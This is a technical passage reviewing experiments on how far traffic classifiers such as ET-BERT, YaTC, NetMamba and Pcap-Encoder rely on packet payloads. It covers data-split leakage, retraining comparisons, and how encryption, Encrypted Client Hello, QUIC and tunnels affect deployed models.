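These classification tests used models trained on labelled data. They do not show whether a dependence on the payload came from pre-training or from the labels. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the payload in most of their experiments, but they separated the two stages of training by comparing frozen and fine-tuned encoders. They also compared a per-flow split with one that assigns packets at random. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for identifying one of 120 CSTNET websites from a single packet:

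| Model | Per-flow split, frozen | Per-flow split, fine-tuned | Random packet split, frozen | Random packet split, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 10.9 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 97.4 |
| YaTC | 15.5 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 98.2 |
| NetMamba | 8.8 | 40.7 | 13.5 | 97.4 |
| netFound | 1.9 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 71.0 |

With the per-flow split, a classifier on top of the frozen ET-BERT labelled only about one packet in nine correctly. The frozen embeddings contained little that separated the websites. When Zhao and colleagues looked at each packet's five nearest neighbours in the embedding space, 71% of packets had no neighbour from the same website. Fine-tuning rearranged the embeddings almost completely, and afterwards all five neighbours came from the same website for 97% of packets.

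Another experiment leads to the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues replaced ET-BERT's pre-trained weights with random values and fine-tuned the model with the random packet split. It reached 97.1%, compared with 97.4% for the pre-trained version, so pre-training contributed almost nothing to the high score.

This limits what the embedding shifts measured by Beltiukov and colleagues can show about classification. Randomizing the payload may move a frozen embedding a long way, but if the original embedding barely identifies the website, classification accuracy can fall only slightly.

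Single packets are a hard test, however, because most later packets in a TLS connection contain hardly anything readable and three of the four models are designed for several packets. Zhao and colleagues gave YaTC and NetMamba five copies of the same packet. They also filled netFound's 72 places with copies and set its timing and direction inputs to constants, which removed much of the information it normally uses.

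Whole flows are a fairer test for these models. Both Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues classified CSTNET flows from their first five packets with a per-flow split, and their accuracies (again in per cent) are similar:

| Model | Zhao and colleagues, frozen | Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuned | Liu and colleagues, frozen | Liu and colleagues, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 20.5 | 55.3 | 17.9 | 62.6 |
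| YaTC | 34.0 | 77.3 | 38.0 | 74.5 |
| NetMamba | 16.9 | 78.3 | 14.4 | 79.4 |

Fine-tuning roughly doubles YaTC's accuracy, roughly triples ET-BERT's and more than quadruples NetMamba's. The models must therefore learn most of what they use to identify a website from the labelled data, including most of any useful dependence on the payload. A payload test on one fine-tuned model is weak evidence of how much the same encoder would rely on the payload after fine-tuning on other traffic.

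Zhao and colleagues also tested netFound on flows, where it scored 28.0% when frozen and 90.8% when fine-tuned, the best result of any model they compared. They attribute this to its complex architecture and its use of packet sizes and timing. netFound takes only 12 payload bytes per packet, so high accuracy on this dataset does not require a large payload input. But it also receives more packets than the other models, so its lead does not show that leaving out payload bytes helps.

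### When packets of one flow are on both sides

The largest differences in the single-packet results come from how packets are split between training and test sets. Assigning them at random raised the fine-tuned ET-BERT's score from 28.0% to 97.4%, mainly because the model could then use sequence numbers and timestamps to match test packets to flows from training. The frozen ET-BERT also received the sequence numbers but improved only from 10.9% to 17.5%, apparently because its encoder, without fine-tuning, did not preserve them in a form the classifier could use.

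The leak may not explain the whole gap, because the two splits also differed in their training data. For the per-flow split, Zhao and colleagues discarded packets from the more common websites so that every website had about the same number of training packets. For the random split, they followed ET-BERT's original procedure and trained on 80% of packets. ET-BERT's score also rose when they classified whole flows with the original proportions and class sizes but kept each flow on one side of the split. Still, accuracy collapsed when they randomized the sequence numbers and timestamps in the test packets, so the leak was clearly the main cause of the high score.

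A random packet split can also hide payload reliance. If sequence numbers leak the label, a model can classify packets without the payload, so removing it barely changes the score. The same model might depend heavily on the payload under a per-flow split, where sequence numbers no longer help. A drop in accuracy after removing the payload is more trustworthy than a stable score, because the model must have been getting something from the payload even with the leak available.

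With a per-flow split, removing the payload does not always affect classification. It made no difference on the 120 websites for Pcap-Encoder, a model that Zhao and colleagues built to read headers.

Per-flow splits are still not standard for single-packet classification. *NetCoFi* (October 2026) calls them stricter and closer to real use, but applies them to two additional datasets, separately from its main comparison on six benchmarks.

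## Why retraining changes the answer

Liu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained their model after altering the payloads, so their 30-point loss may or may not include the effect of retraining. This matters because retraining can recover much of the score lost when the input changes. In two sets of experiments on header fields, it recovered between about a third and all of the loss.

### Three conditions and three differences

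Write $F(a\to b)$ for the score of a model trained on version $a$ of a dataset and tested on version $b$. Let $R$ be the original data and $t$ the same data after some change, such as blanking the payloads. A full comparison needs three scores. $F(R\to R)$ is the ordinary benchmark score. $F(R\to t)$ comes from a test-only change, in which researchers alter the test data and run the model they already have. $F(t\to t)$ comes from a matched change, in which they alter the training data in the same way and train the model again from the same starting point. The differences are the test-only drop $D$, the recovery after retraining $C$ and the residual gap $G$:

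$$D = F(R\to R)-F(R\to t)$$

$$C = F(t\to t)-F(R\to t)$$

$$G = F(R\to R)-F(t\to t)$$

It follows that $D=C+G$. A model trained on altered data should do at least as well on such data as one trained without it, so $C$ is rarely negative except by chance. The test-only drop is therefore usually at least as large as the residual gap.

The drop measures how much worse one fixed model does when payloads are encrypted or missing. The model may do worse because it has lost information it was using, or because the input is unlike anything in its training data. The gap measures how much is still lost after the model is retrained on such traffic. The gap is noisier because it compares two training runs, while the drop compares two tests of the same weights.

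### Zeroing the addresses

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu and colleagues ran all three conditions on IP addresses. They either set the addresses to zero or remapped them, giving each flow its own substitute addresses so that a server no longer had the same address in every flow. YaTC and NetMamba classified five-packet flows from USTC-TFC2016, the dataset of malware and ordinary applications. ET-BERT classified single packets from the 120 websites of CSTNET-TLS 1.3. These are the Macro-F1 scores in per cent, with the differences in points:

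| Model | Change | Original | Test-only | Matched | Drop | Recovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | Zeroed | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 11.1 | −0.1 |
| YaTC | Remapped | 99.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| NetMamba | Zeroed | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| NetMamba | Remapped | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.2 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| ET-BERT | Zeroed | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 78.1 | 31.0 | 47.1 |
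| ET-BERT | Remapped | 82.4 | 5.4 | 33.0 | 77.0 | 27.6 | 49.4 |

YaTC and NetMamba lost 10 to 13 points in the test-only condition and almost nothing after retraining. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop largely reflects the mismatch between training and test inputs. They may be right, but the same numbers would appear if the original models relied on the addresses and the retrained ones learned to use another feature. The remapping results slightly favour this second explanation, because substitute addresses look more like real ones than zeros do, yet they reduced performance nearly as much.

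A retrained model with a zero gap may still rely on shortcuts. Most sessions in USTC-TFC2016 count as unencrypted, so the dataset contains plenty of other easy clues, some of them tied to particular machines. When Yu and colleagues split the data so that no machine opened connections in both the training and test sets, YaTC's Macro-F1 on this dataset fell from 99.1% to 75.2%, and NetMamba's fell from 98.7% to 75.4%. They did not repeat the address experiment under that split, so the retrained models may have replaced one shortcut with another.

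ET-BERT's gap of 47 points may not be due to the model alone, because the dataset and the unit of classification changed too. Results from a simpler classifier in the same paper suggest that the dataset accounts for much of the gap. When this classifier, which uses named header fields, was retrained without the source address, its score fell by 22.4 points on CSTNET but only 0.2 on USTC-TFC2016.

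The paper does not name the split behind the ET-BERT result, but the matched score of 35.3% strongly suggests a per-flow split or something equally strict. If packets from one flow had been in both the training and test sets, ET-BERT could have used sequence numbers once the addresses were gone. Zhao and colleagues obtained a Macro-F1 of 96.8% that way from an ET-BERT that never received addresses.

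### Lost information or a poor fit with pre-training

Yu and colleagues note that ET-BERT's gap could exist because the addresses contain information that no other field supplies, or because the pre-trained encoder handles the altered input poorly and fine-tuning does not fix this.

Models without any pre-training help to separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues trained four of them on hand-picked header fields, with and without IP addresses, and tested them on single CSTNET packets with a per-flow split:

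| Model | Macro-F1 with addresses (%) | Macro-F1 without (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 | 41.8 |
| Small neural network | 68.8 | 30.5 | 38.3 |

All four lost about 40 points, so lost information probably accounts for most of ET-BERT's 47-point drop. The comparison is rough because these models received different fields and a differently balanced training set. The pre-training explanation is also open to doubt for ET-BERT, whose developers describe removing the whole IP header from their data. If they also did so for pre-training, the encoder had no more exposure to real addresses than to zeros in their place.

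How far a model can adapt depends on how much of it researchers retrain. Zhao and colleagues froze the encoder of their own model, Pcap-Encoder, and trained only a new head on packets without addresses. The model's Macro-F1 on the 120 websites fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. The new head could adapt to the altered input but the encoder could not, so this experiment lies somewhere between changing only the test data and retraining the whole model.

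At the other extreme, researchers can also repeat the pre-training. *ProtoTab* repeated it for four byte-based models, using the same unlabelled backbone traffic and the same restricted set of fields as for its own model. This rules out a mismatch with pre-training as an explanation. But *ProtoTab* withheld payloads together with addresses, most port numbers, sequence numbers and several other fields, so the scores do not isolate the effect of removing payloads.

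### Sequence numbers and timestamps

The other complete comparison concerns the fields that let a model match packets to flows. ET-BERT's accuracy on randomly split CSTNET packets fell from 97.4% to 19.5% when Zhao and colleagues randomized the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets alone. When they removed this information from both training and test packets, accuracy was 52.2%. Retraining therefore recovers 32.7 of the 77.9 points lost, leaving accuracy 45.2 points below the original.

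The altered packets evidently still contained enough information to label at least half of them correctly. The original model labeled only a fifth correctly because a random sequence number matches no flow, or the wrong one. Accuracy can therefore drop sharply when only the test data is altered, even if the input still contains a lot of useful information.

This gap probably arose because the removed fields revealed the correct class. A poor fit with pre-training is an unlikely cause, since ET-BERT had reached almost the same accuracy on the original packets when it started from random weights. Losing those 45 points would not matter to an operator, because new flows do not share sequence numbers with the training data. Zhao and colleagues add that some leakage inflates even the 52.2%.

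The same caution applies to addresses. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the share of source addresses that appeared in both training and test data. Raising that share from none to all increased ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 points when the model could see hardware addresses, IP addresses and ports, but by only about 8 points when it could not. A residual gap measures a field's value on the benchmark, and the field may be worth much less on a network with other servers.

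### An invented example with payloads

Suppose a researcher tests two classifiers on the same websites and then blanks every payload. The following Macro-F1 scores are made up:

| Invented model | Original | Test-only | Matched | Drop | Recovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 86 | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 72 | 73 | 18 | 1 | 17 |

Model A receives all the header fields but has learned to use the server's handshake reply, which is the easier clue. It fails badly without the payload, but after retraining it can get nearly all the necessary information from the headers. Model B receives only a few header fields, already uses them fully, and takes the rest of its information from the payload. Retraining barely helps Model B because those few fields contain little information it doesn't already use.

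A is the more payload-dependent model by the test-only scores, but B is by the matched scores. An operator who has to run the classifier as delivered should prefer B, because the test-only drop applies. If the operator can retrain, the matched gap applies instead and A is the better choice. Retraining does not necessarily require new labels, because the operator can blank the payloads in recordings that are already labelled.

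### What to put in place of the payload

With addresses, zeroing and remapping gave similar results. With payloads, the replacement could matter much more, as a toy classifier shows. It distinguishes two websites using one header clue $h$ and one payload clue $p$, each equal to 1 for the first site and −1 for the second. It computes

$$s = h + 2p$$

and picks the first site if $s$ is positive. On the original data it is always right. If a researcher sets $p$ to zero, $s$ equals $h$ and the classifier is still always right, so the test-only drop is zero. If the researcher instead sets $p$ to 1 or −1 at random, $p$ outweighs $h$ and the classifier is right only half the time, a drop of 50 points. A retrained classifier would rely on $h$ and be right in both cases, which makes the gap zero for either replacement.

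In a real model, zero is not always neutral. To YaTC, for example, a packet with a blanked payload looks like one that had none. Each replacement removes different information and corresponds to a different situation on a network:

| Replacement | What stays in the input | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Headers, including the packet's original length | Packets cut off after their headers |
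| A constant other than zero | Headers and visible payload length | No real traffic |
| Random bytes throughout | Headers and visible payload length | No real TLS connection, since the record headers are gone |
| Random bytes in the ciphertext only | Headers, length and visible payload fields | The same connection encrypted with a different key |
| Plaintext sent again over TLS | The content's approximate length, plus a new handshake | An old application after it adopts encryption |

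Replacing payloads with zeros is the right choice for an operator whose recordings lack payloads, but it suits studies of encryption poorly because it can also erase the payload length, which encryption leaves visible. Random bytes preserve the length, but replacing the whole payload with them also removes the handshake. A model's score may then fall because the model relied on the handshake or because its training data included no connections without one.

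For traffic that is already encrypted, replacing only the ciphertext with random bytes has practically the same effect as decrypting the records and encrypting them with another key. With random bytes, the researcher also doesn't need the original keys, which public datasets seldom include.

Re-encryption is more useful for the older datasets, whose payloads are largely readable. A researcher could replay the application data through a TLS 1.3 connection and record the resulting traffic. This would hide the content, add a handshake and add 22 bytes to each unpadded record. Replacing the payload with zeros or random bytes doesn't reproduce all these changes. But replaying also changes timing and sequence numbers, so for a fair comparison the researcher would also need to replay the plaintext over the same network.

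Wickramasinghe and colleagues retrained YaTC for every condition in their ciphertext-only tests. Its residual gap was zero when the replacement bytes were random and −0.09 when they were constant. The constant bytes helped the model by making the length easier to detect.

*RepTC* (2026) tests very small classifiers built for cheap connected devices, and compares zeros with random bytes in the test-only condition. It inserts the bytes at packet boundaries in the test sessions and crops the result to the usual input length. It then trains the same designs on a mixture of half original samples, a quarter with inserted zeros and a quarter with inserted random bytes. The table shows Macro-F1 in per cent for insertions equal to 30% of the input. The Edge-IIoTset dataset contains industrial sensor traffic and attacks.

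| Test data | ISCXVPN2016 | USTC-TFC2016 | Edge-IIoTset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Zeros inserted, test-only | 80.9 | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| Random bytes inserted, test-only | 76.7 | 73.1 | 40.8 |
| Random bytes inserted, after mixed training | 89.0 | 93.1 | 82.7 |
| Original, after mixed training | 91.4 | 93.6 | 85.8 |

Random bytes lowered scores more than zeros did on all three datasets, and mixed training recovered between two thirds and three quarters of the loss from random bytes. The remaining gap is 6 points on the first two datasets and 16 on the third. Mixed training itself probably causes much of this gap, since scores on the original data fell by 4, 6 and 13 points.

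These experiments only partly show the effect of removing payloads. The inserted bytes shifted the original bytes to new positions and pushed some out of the input, but they did not replace the payload. On ISCXVPN2016, inserting 5% did as much harm as inserting 30%, which suggests that the shift in position mattered more than the number of bytes inserted.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have run all three conditions on payloads. In their embedding test, Beltiukov and colleagues changed only the test data and gave no classification scores. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained a new model for each condition because they considered this fairer, so their header-only results give residual gaps but no drops. They could have obtained the missing scores with little extra work by running their existing baseline models on the altered test data.

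Zhao and colleagues also made a matched change when they removed payloads from Pcap-Encoder's input. The residual gap was negligible on the 120 websites but 4.3 points on the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, where more of the payload is readable. Pcap-Encoder was built to read headers, so its small gaps are weak evidence about models trained on payload bytes.

Liu and colleagues' model lost 29.7 points with random payloads. If that is a test-only drop, the residual gap is probably no larger. If it is the residual gap, an operator who used the original model unchanged would probably lose at least that much.

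## What can fail in a deployed system

Networks keep changing after developers train a classifier. Applications adopt encryption, browsers begin to hide server names, and operators move their recording equipment or stop storing packet contents, all of which alters the payloads that reach the model. Measurements on live networks show how common some of these changes are, including how widely clients hide server names. But no published study appears to have followed a payload-based classifier on a live network and observed it failing when the payloads changed, so the failures described here are mostly inferences from laboratory tests of how models respond.

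### Applications that switch to encryption

When an application from one of the older public datasets switches to TLS, a model trained on that dataset loses the readable strings it may have learned to recognize. Only the handshake, the headers and the payload length remain, and the model may use these badly because the strings made them unnecessary during training.

Nobody appears to have tested this by encrypting the same application data and running the unchanged model on it. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who removed the plaintext flows from the non-VPN part of the ISCX data before training and testing. On the remaining flows, the fine-tuned ET-BERT had a Macro-F1 of 56.9%, YaTC 61.3% and NetMamba 65.6%. Their own model, AlignTraffic, reached 83.9%, so the encrypted flows still contained plenty of usable information. But all four models had trained on encrypted flows,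 and versions trained on plaintext would probably do worse.

### Missing and shortened handshakes

Wickramasinghe and colleagues point out that the handshake may be absent when a client resumes an earlier session. In TLS 1.3, a resumed connection still opens with a Client Hello and a Server Hello, but the server does not resend its certificate. In the CSTNET connection described earlier, the server's first two packets held 2,729 bytes of payload, much of it probably the certificate. On a resumed connection, that reply would shrink to perhaps a few hundred bytes, and a model that had learned the typical size of a site's certificate would lose that clue. The reply would also fit in one packet, so every later packet would move one position earlier in the model's input.

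If a recording starts late, the whole handshake is missing. This happens to connections that are already open when recording begins, but it can also result from how monitoring software keeps its records. *PLM-NIDS* (Sharma, 2026) describes an intrusion detector that closes a flow's record after 120 seconds without a packet. If a connection pauses for longer than that, its next packet counts as the start of a new flow. A model that takes the first five packets of each flow would then get five packets from the middle of the connection.

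Shuffling the bytes of the first payload cut AlignTraffic's accuracy from 90% to 61%, even though the payload's length and all five headers stayed in place. A capture that starts late loses that length and those headers too. Liu and colleagues' results for single packets give a rough idea of how hard the task becomes. Given one packet from a CSTNET connection, AlignTraffic had a Macro-F1 of only 25.0%, compared with 89.2% for the first five packets together. They had trained it on single packets, so unfamiliar input does not explain the low score. The loss from a late capture should be smaller, because five packets from mid-connection would contain more information than one.

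AlignTraffic was the best model on whole flows, but on single packets it came behind ByteBERT (37.2%), YaTC (33.3%) and NetMamba (29.3%). A conventional classifier that used named protocol fields beat them all with 63.7%. A benchmark built from the start of each connection can therefore rank the wrong model first for a network where recordings often start late.

### Encrypted Client Hello

Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) define Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*. The document became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026, as RFC 9849. The client writes two Client Hello messages. The inner one contains the real server name and other sensitive fields, such as the list of application protocols the client supports. The client encrypts the inner message with the provider's public key, which it usually gets from the domain name system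 (DNS), and places the result in an extension of the outer message. The outer message is readable but names only the provider's public-facing server.

With Encrypted Client Hello, the server name field in the model's input still contains a valid name, but many unrelated sites share it. Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues, in *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, found that single configurations under the name cloudflare-ech.com often covered more than a million domains. A model that had learned to map names to labels might give all of these sites the same label.

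ECH does not encrypt the server's reply, and AlignTraffic depended heavily on the reply's visible fields. But ECH works best when servers behind the same provider support the same TLS versions and ciphers and respond in the same way, which Rescorla and colleagues make a condition for sites to be indistinguishable. Where providers achieve this, the reply's visible fields would no longer separate those sites either.

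Hidden names were still uncommon in 2025. Hajda and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains that February and found that 1.1 million, or 8.2%, supported ECH. Cloudflare, which had switched it on by default for its free customers the year before, accounted for 99.99% of those. In Firefox usage data from April to September 2025, about 21% of users made at least one ECH connection on a typical day. Genuine ECH handshakes numbered only about 180 million a day, while more than 60 billion others contained a dummy extension filled with random bytes, so genuine use was about 0.3% of the two combined. Browsers send the dummies so that network equipment does not come to treat the extension as unusual.

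Those handshake counts cover connections over TCP. The best figures for QUIC, the newer transport protocol that many large websites use, come from a university campus with about 35,000 students. Merlach, Trevisan and Giordano (2025), in *Encrypted Client Hello Is Coming*, found an ECH extension in 59% of the campus's QUIC connections in February 2025. Only 1.5% of those extensions were genuine, or about 0.9% of the campus's QUIC connections.

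These measurements may have missed some ECH traffic. Mücke, Gasser and colleagues (2025) found in *POSTER* that Meta's servers also support ECH, although Meta does not publish the configuration in the DNS. The standard allows software to include the configuration, so Meta's own apps could use ECH without showing up in a scan. The campus study would also have missed this traffic, because it counted an extension as genuine only if the visible name was Cloudflare's. The figures all predate the final standard, so current use may be higher.

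ECH also hides less than a count of handshakes suggests. Hajda and colleagues loaded about 151,000 websites that advertised it and checked whether every request used both ECH and encrypted DNS. On 8.9% of the sites, at least one request to the site's own domain failed to use both, often because a subdomain such as "www" or "cdn" lacked ECH. In total, 99.7% of page loads exposed at least one server name, usually a third party's. A monitor that combines a user's connections could use names from neighbouring flows, but a model that labels each flow separately cannot.

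ET-BERT, YaTC, NetMamba and netFound do not appear to have been tested on genuine ECH traffic. Replacing the server name with random bytes lowered YaTC's score by only about six points after retraining, so ECH may have little effect on models that never learned to recognize server names well. Merlach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other machine-learning models could sometimes still identify sites behind ECH, given suitable training data.

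Even the dummy extensions can affect a byte-level model. On the campus network they were up to about 250 bytes long. If one comes before the server name, it can push the name out of a fixed input window, although the name is still readable.

### QUIC and header-only captures

QUIC runs over UDP and encrypts nearly all of its own transport fields, so a byte-level model loses TCP's sequence numbers, flags and window size, as well as the readable handshake. Anyone can still decrypt the first handshake packets by deriving the keys from their headers. The monitoring software that Merlach and colleagues used does this automatically, and in one month it logged 106 million connections to 95,500 different server names. But a classifier that takes raw bytes receives the encrypted version unless its developers add the decryption step. None of the payload tests on the four models isolates QUIC, so the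 size of the loss is unknown.

The best evidence on header-only captures comes from YaTC, which lost an average of 14 points without payloads when its input began at the start of a connection. YaTC lost this much even after retraining, so an unchanged model would probably lose more. A payload-only model would have no input, so its failure would be easy to notice.

### Tunnels and Tor

A VPN encrypts whole packets, including their headers, and sends them inside new packets addressed to the VPN server. An observer outside the tunnel sees one long flow that mixes the user's applications together. Tor, an anonymity network, sends traffic through several relays in fixed-size cells over TLS connections, so an observer sees Tor's own handshake whatever the application. The fixed cell size also hides much of the length information that survives ordinary encryption.

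Liu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on single packets from the ISCX Tor data, using a per-flow split. These are the results after training on Tor traffic:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlignTraffic | 61.3 | 25.8 |
| ByteBERT | 62.6 | 25.7 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 63.5 | 22.5 |
| TrafficDCNet | 44.7 | 20.6 |
| ET-BERT | 55.1 | 19.3 |
| YaTC | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Conventional classifier | 8.9 | 3.2 |
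| NetMamba | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The models with about 60% accuracy and a Macro-F1 near 25% probably recognize one or two common classes and little else. Pcap-Encoder, which uses headers, comes within about three points of the best payload-based model, so the payload seems to have added little.

The exact scores are not very reliable because the filtered dataset has only 68 flows. If Liu and colleagues split them in half, as they did with the other ISCX data, the test set had about 34 flows, and a few unusual connections could change the result for a whole class. The models had also trained on Tor traffic, so the table shows how little they could learn from it, but not how a model trained only on ordinary connections would handle Tor traffic.

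On single packets from the VPN part of the ISCX data, AlignTraffic had a Macro-F1 of 83.4%, higher than its 74.3% on the non-VPN part. This is surprising because a tunnel should make classification harder. One possible reason is that some of the packets were recorded before the VPN wrapped them. The filtered data contains 966 separate flows, whereas a tunnel seen from outside normally appears as a single flow. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can classify traffic inside a VPN tunnel.

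### New machines and new places

A classifier can also collapse on a new network while every payload is intact. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, testing on unseen machines, which lowered YaTC's Macro-F1 on USTC-TFC2016 by 24 points, did even more damage on ISCXVPN2016 (Macro-F1 in per cent):

| Model | Random split of flows | Unseen machines |
|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| NetMamba | 72.6 | 23.6 |
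| Linear classifier | 50.2 | 18.9 |

YaTC lost 55 points although nobody had removed or encrypted anything, so missing payloads cannot explain any of the loss. The linear classifier, which uses named packet fields instead of raw payload bytes, lost 31 points. Payload content may still have contributed to YaTC's loss, since most sessions in this dataset count as unencrypted and readable text can identify a particular machine or its software. If an operator installed YaTC on a new network that records only headers and saw a similar drop, the missing payloads would seem the obvious cause but might not be. To find out, the operator would have to test the model on the same new machines with and without payloads.

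Moving a model to another city did much less harm. Liu and colleagues trained AlignTraffic on 887,781 samples from one region and tested it without retraining on traffic from Beijing and Xi'an. Its macro-F1 was 96.1% in Beijing and 88.7% in Xi'an, compared with 95.4% and 84.0% for an existing industrial system. Liu and colleagues give no score for the original region, so it is unclear how much either system lost by moving. Each system's score differed by 7 to 11 points between the two cities, with no reported difference in how much of the payload was available.

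### Why nobody may notice

A classifier does not stop working when its input changes. For each class $k$, the head computes a score $z_k$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model's class probabilities add up to 1 for any input, and it returns the most probable class, so a flow with blank or scrambled payloads gets a label just as an ordinary flow does. The probability doesn't reliably warn of the problem, because an unfamiliar input can produce larger scores. With two classes, scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 88%, while scores of 6 and 0 give it 99.8%. The highest probability may therefore increase when accuracy drops.

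Rerunning the model on archived test data does not show whether it still works on live traffic. The archived data usually comes from the same recordings as the training data and has the same kind of payloads, so the score stays the same however much the network changes.

New test data helps only if its labels do not depend on the fields that are disappearing. If an operator labels new flows by server name, connections that use ECH will either drop out of the test or all be labeled with the provider's name. If they drop out, the test covers only connections with readable names, so the model's score will be too high.

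An average over mixed traffic also makes the problem look smaller. Suppose 30% of connections arrive without a usable handshake, and AlignTraffic's accuracies with the first payload intact (90.35%) and shuffled (61.14%) apply to the two groups. The overall accuracy is then

$$0.7\cdot 90.35 + 0.3\cdot 61.14 \approx 81.6\%$$

This is a loss of nine points overall, but the model mislabels almost four in ten of the affected connections.

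### What errors cost

Traffic management usually uses broad classes, such as calls, video and downloads. A wrong label may put a call in a slow queue, but users notice and complain, so the failure is less likely to stay hidden. Errors on small flows hardly matter, because they carry little of the traffic. Timing is a bigger problem, because the network has to choose a queue within the first few packets, which change most when a handshake is missing or hidden.

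Application identification needs much finer labels, and a high accuracy can hide poor results for most applications. Liu and colleagues' payload-only industrial dataset, with its 165 applications, is a good example:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlignTraffic | 94.5 | 51.3 |
| ET-BERT | 67.9 | 48.2 |
| YaTC | 82.9 | 42.9 |
| System already in use | 92.2 | 42.4 |

The deployed system labels 92% of flows correctly but has the lowest Macro-F1 of the four. It evidently does well on common applications and badly on many others. Its accuracy would hardly change if it stopped recognizing a rare application altogether.

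These results come closer to real operation than most. The test set has about 2.8 million samples, and its mix of applications follows the mix in deployment. But scripts operated the applications, and Liu and colleagues left out flows with fewer than eight packets. The possible label leak mentioned earlier could also have inflated the scores.

In intrusion detection, attacks are rare and a missed attack raises no alarm, so a drop in the detection rate is hard to see in the number of alarms. A hypothetical network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them hostile. A detector that catches 90 of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary flows produces about 1,090 alarms a day. If the attackers switch to encryption and the detector catches only 50, the total falls to about 1,050, a change of less than 4% that analysts would probably not notice. They would notice if the false alarm rate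 rose to 1%, because there would be about 10,000 alarms a day.

Detectors that read only headers avoid this failure, but the evidence on how well they work is thin. Sharma trained one on CIC-IDS2017 and reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. This is the probability that a random attack flow gets a higher score than a random ordinary flow, so guessing would give 0.5. But Sharma labelled every flow from the four attack days as an attack, so 83% of the test flows were labelled as attacks, when the real share was 17% according to the paper's own breakdown. About four in five of the flows labelled as attacks were therefore ordinary traffic, and the detector may have learned to distinguish Monday's traffic from traffic on the four attack days.

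### Payloads that senders control

Senders choose what their payloads contain, so they can influence any model that uses payloads as input. Attackers have a reason to do this, as does anyone whose traffic a network blocks or slows down. Senders also control the size and timing of their packets, so they can influence models that don't use payloads too. They have less freedom with addresses, because a reply has to reach the right machine.

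In a peer-reviewed study, Hajda and colleagues found misleading names in actual use. Eight ECH configurations on Amazon servers in Tokyo and three on servers of the hosting company Hetzner in Helsinki gave google.com as their public name, which is the name an observer sees. They suggest that the name may have been chosen to disguise the destination, but they did not test whether such names would mislead a classifier. The researchers found the mismatch by looking up which network each server's IP address belonged to. An operator can make the same check from the packet header alone.

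## Designs that rely less on payloads

Several developers have built classifiers that read little or none of the payload. With less payload data, a model relies more on its other inputs, so each design has its own dependence. The scores below come from different tasks and should not be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Payload it reads | Score and task | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
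| Pcap-Encoder | All, but trained to ignore it | Macro-F1 63.7%, single packets, 120 websites | IP addresses |
| LightGBM on header fields | None | Macro-F1 82.4%, same task | IP addresses |
| PLM-NIDS | None | ROC-AUC 0.75, attack detection | Similarity to one day's traffic |
| netFound | First 12 bytes per packet | Macro-F1 89.7%, flows, 120 websites | Probably packet sizes and timing |
| Traffic-MoE | First 40 bytes per packet | Macro-F1 93.1%, flows, ten kinds of service | Packet lengths and timing |
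| AlignTraffic | Payload bytes of five packets | Macro-F1 89.2%, flows, 120 websites | The server's handshake reply |

All six scores come from per-flow splits that did not also separate recording periods or machines. YaTC lost 24 to 55 points when tested on unseen machines.

### Pcap-Encoder

Zhao and colleagues built their header-reading model, Pcap-Encoder, on T5, a language model that answers questions about a passage of text. They turned each packet into text by writing every two bytes as a four-digit hexadecimal number, so an ordinary IPv4 packet begins with "4500".

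In the first stage of training, the encoder learns how packets are laid out. It computes a vector of 768 numbers for each packet token and averages the vectors into a single embedding. A decoder then rebuilds the original packet from that embedding alone. ET-BERT's training hides part of the input, but this encoder receives the whole packet. The task is hard only because everything has to fit into one embedding. Zhao and colleagues used about 500,000 packets from two public collections and their own campus network. They randomized the IP addresses and time-to-live values to keep the model from memorizing common ones.

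In the second stage, the model answers questions about packets. Zhao and colleagues generated 50,000 questions of eight types. The answers to five types are values in the header: the source address, the destination address, the time to live, the packet's identification number or the TCP checksum. The answers to the other three types have to be worked out, such as whether the IP checksum is correct or how long the payload is. No question is about the payload's content. The model answered 98.2% of the test questions correctly.

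A small two-layer neural network picks a label from the embedding. Both training stages help on the 120 websites of CSTNET-TLS 1.3, where Macro-F1 falls from 63.7% to 57.2% without the reconstruction stage and to 2.5% without either stage. On the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, the reconstruction stage makes no clear difference (71.0% with it and 72.1% without).

Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the packets from both the training and the test data, with the encoder frozen. These are the Macro-F1 scores in per cent:

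| Input | 16 applications | 120 websites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole packet | 71.0 | 63.7 |
| Without payload | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Without IP addresses | 52.5 | 13.0 |
| Without IP and TCP headers | 16.4 | 1.5 |

On the website task, the payload contributes a tenth of a point, so the classifier no longer relies on it. The addresses contribute about 51 points. The 1.5% in the last row does not prove that payloads are useless for this task, because the question stage did not train the encoder to preserve their content.

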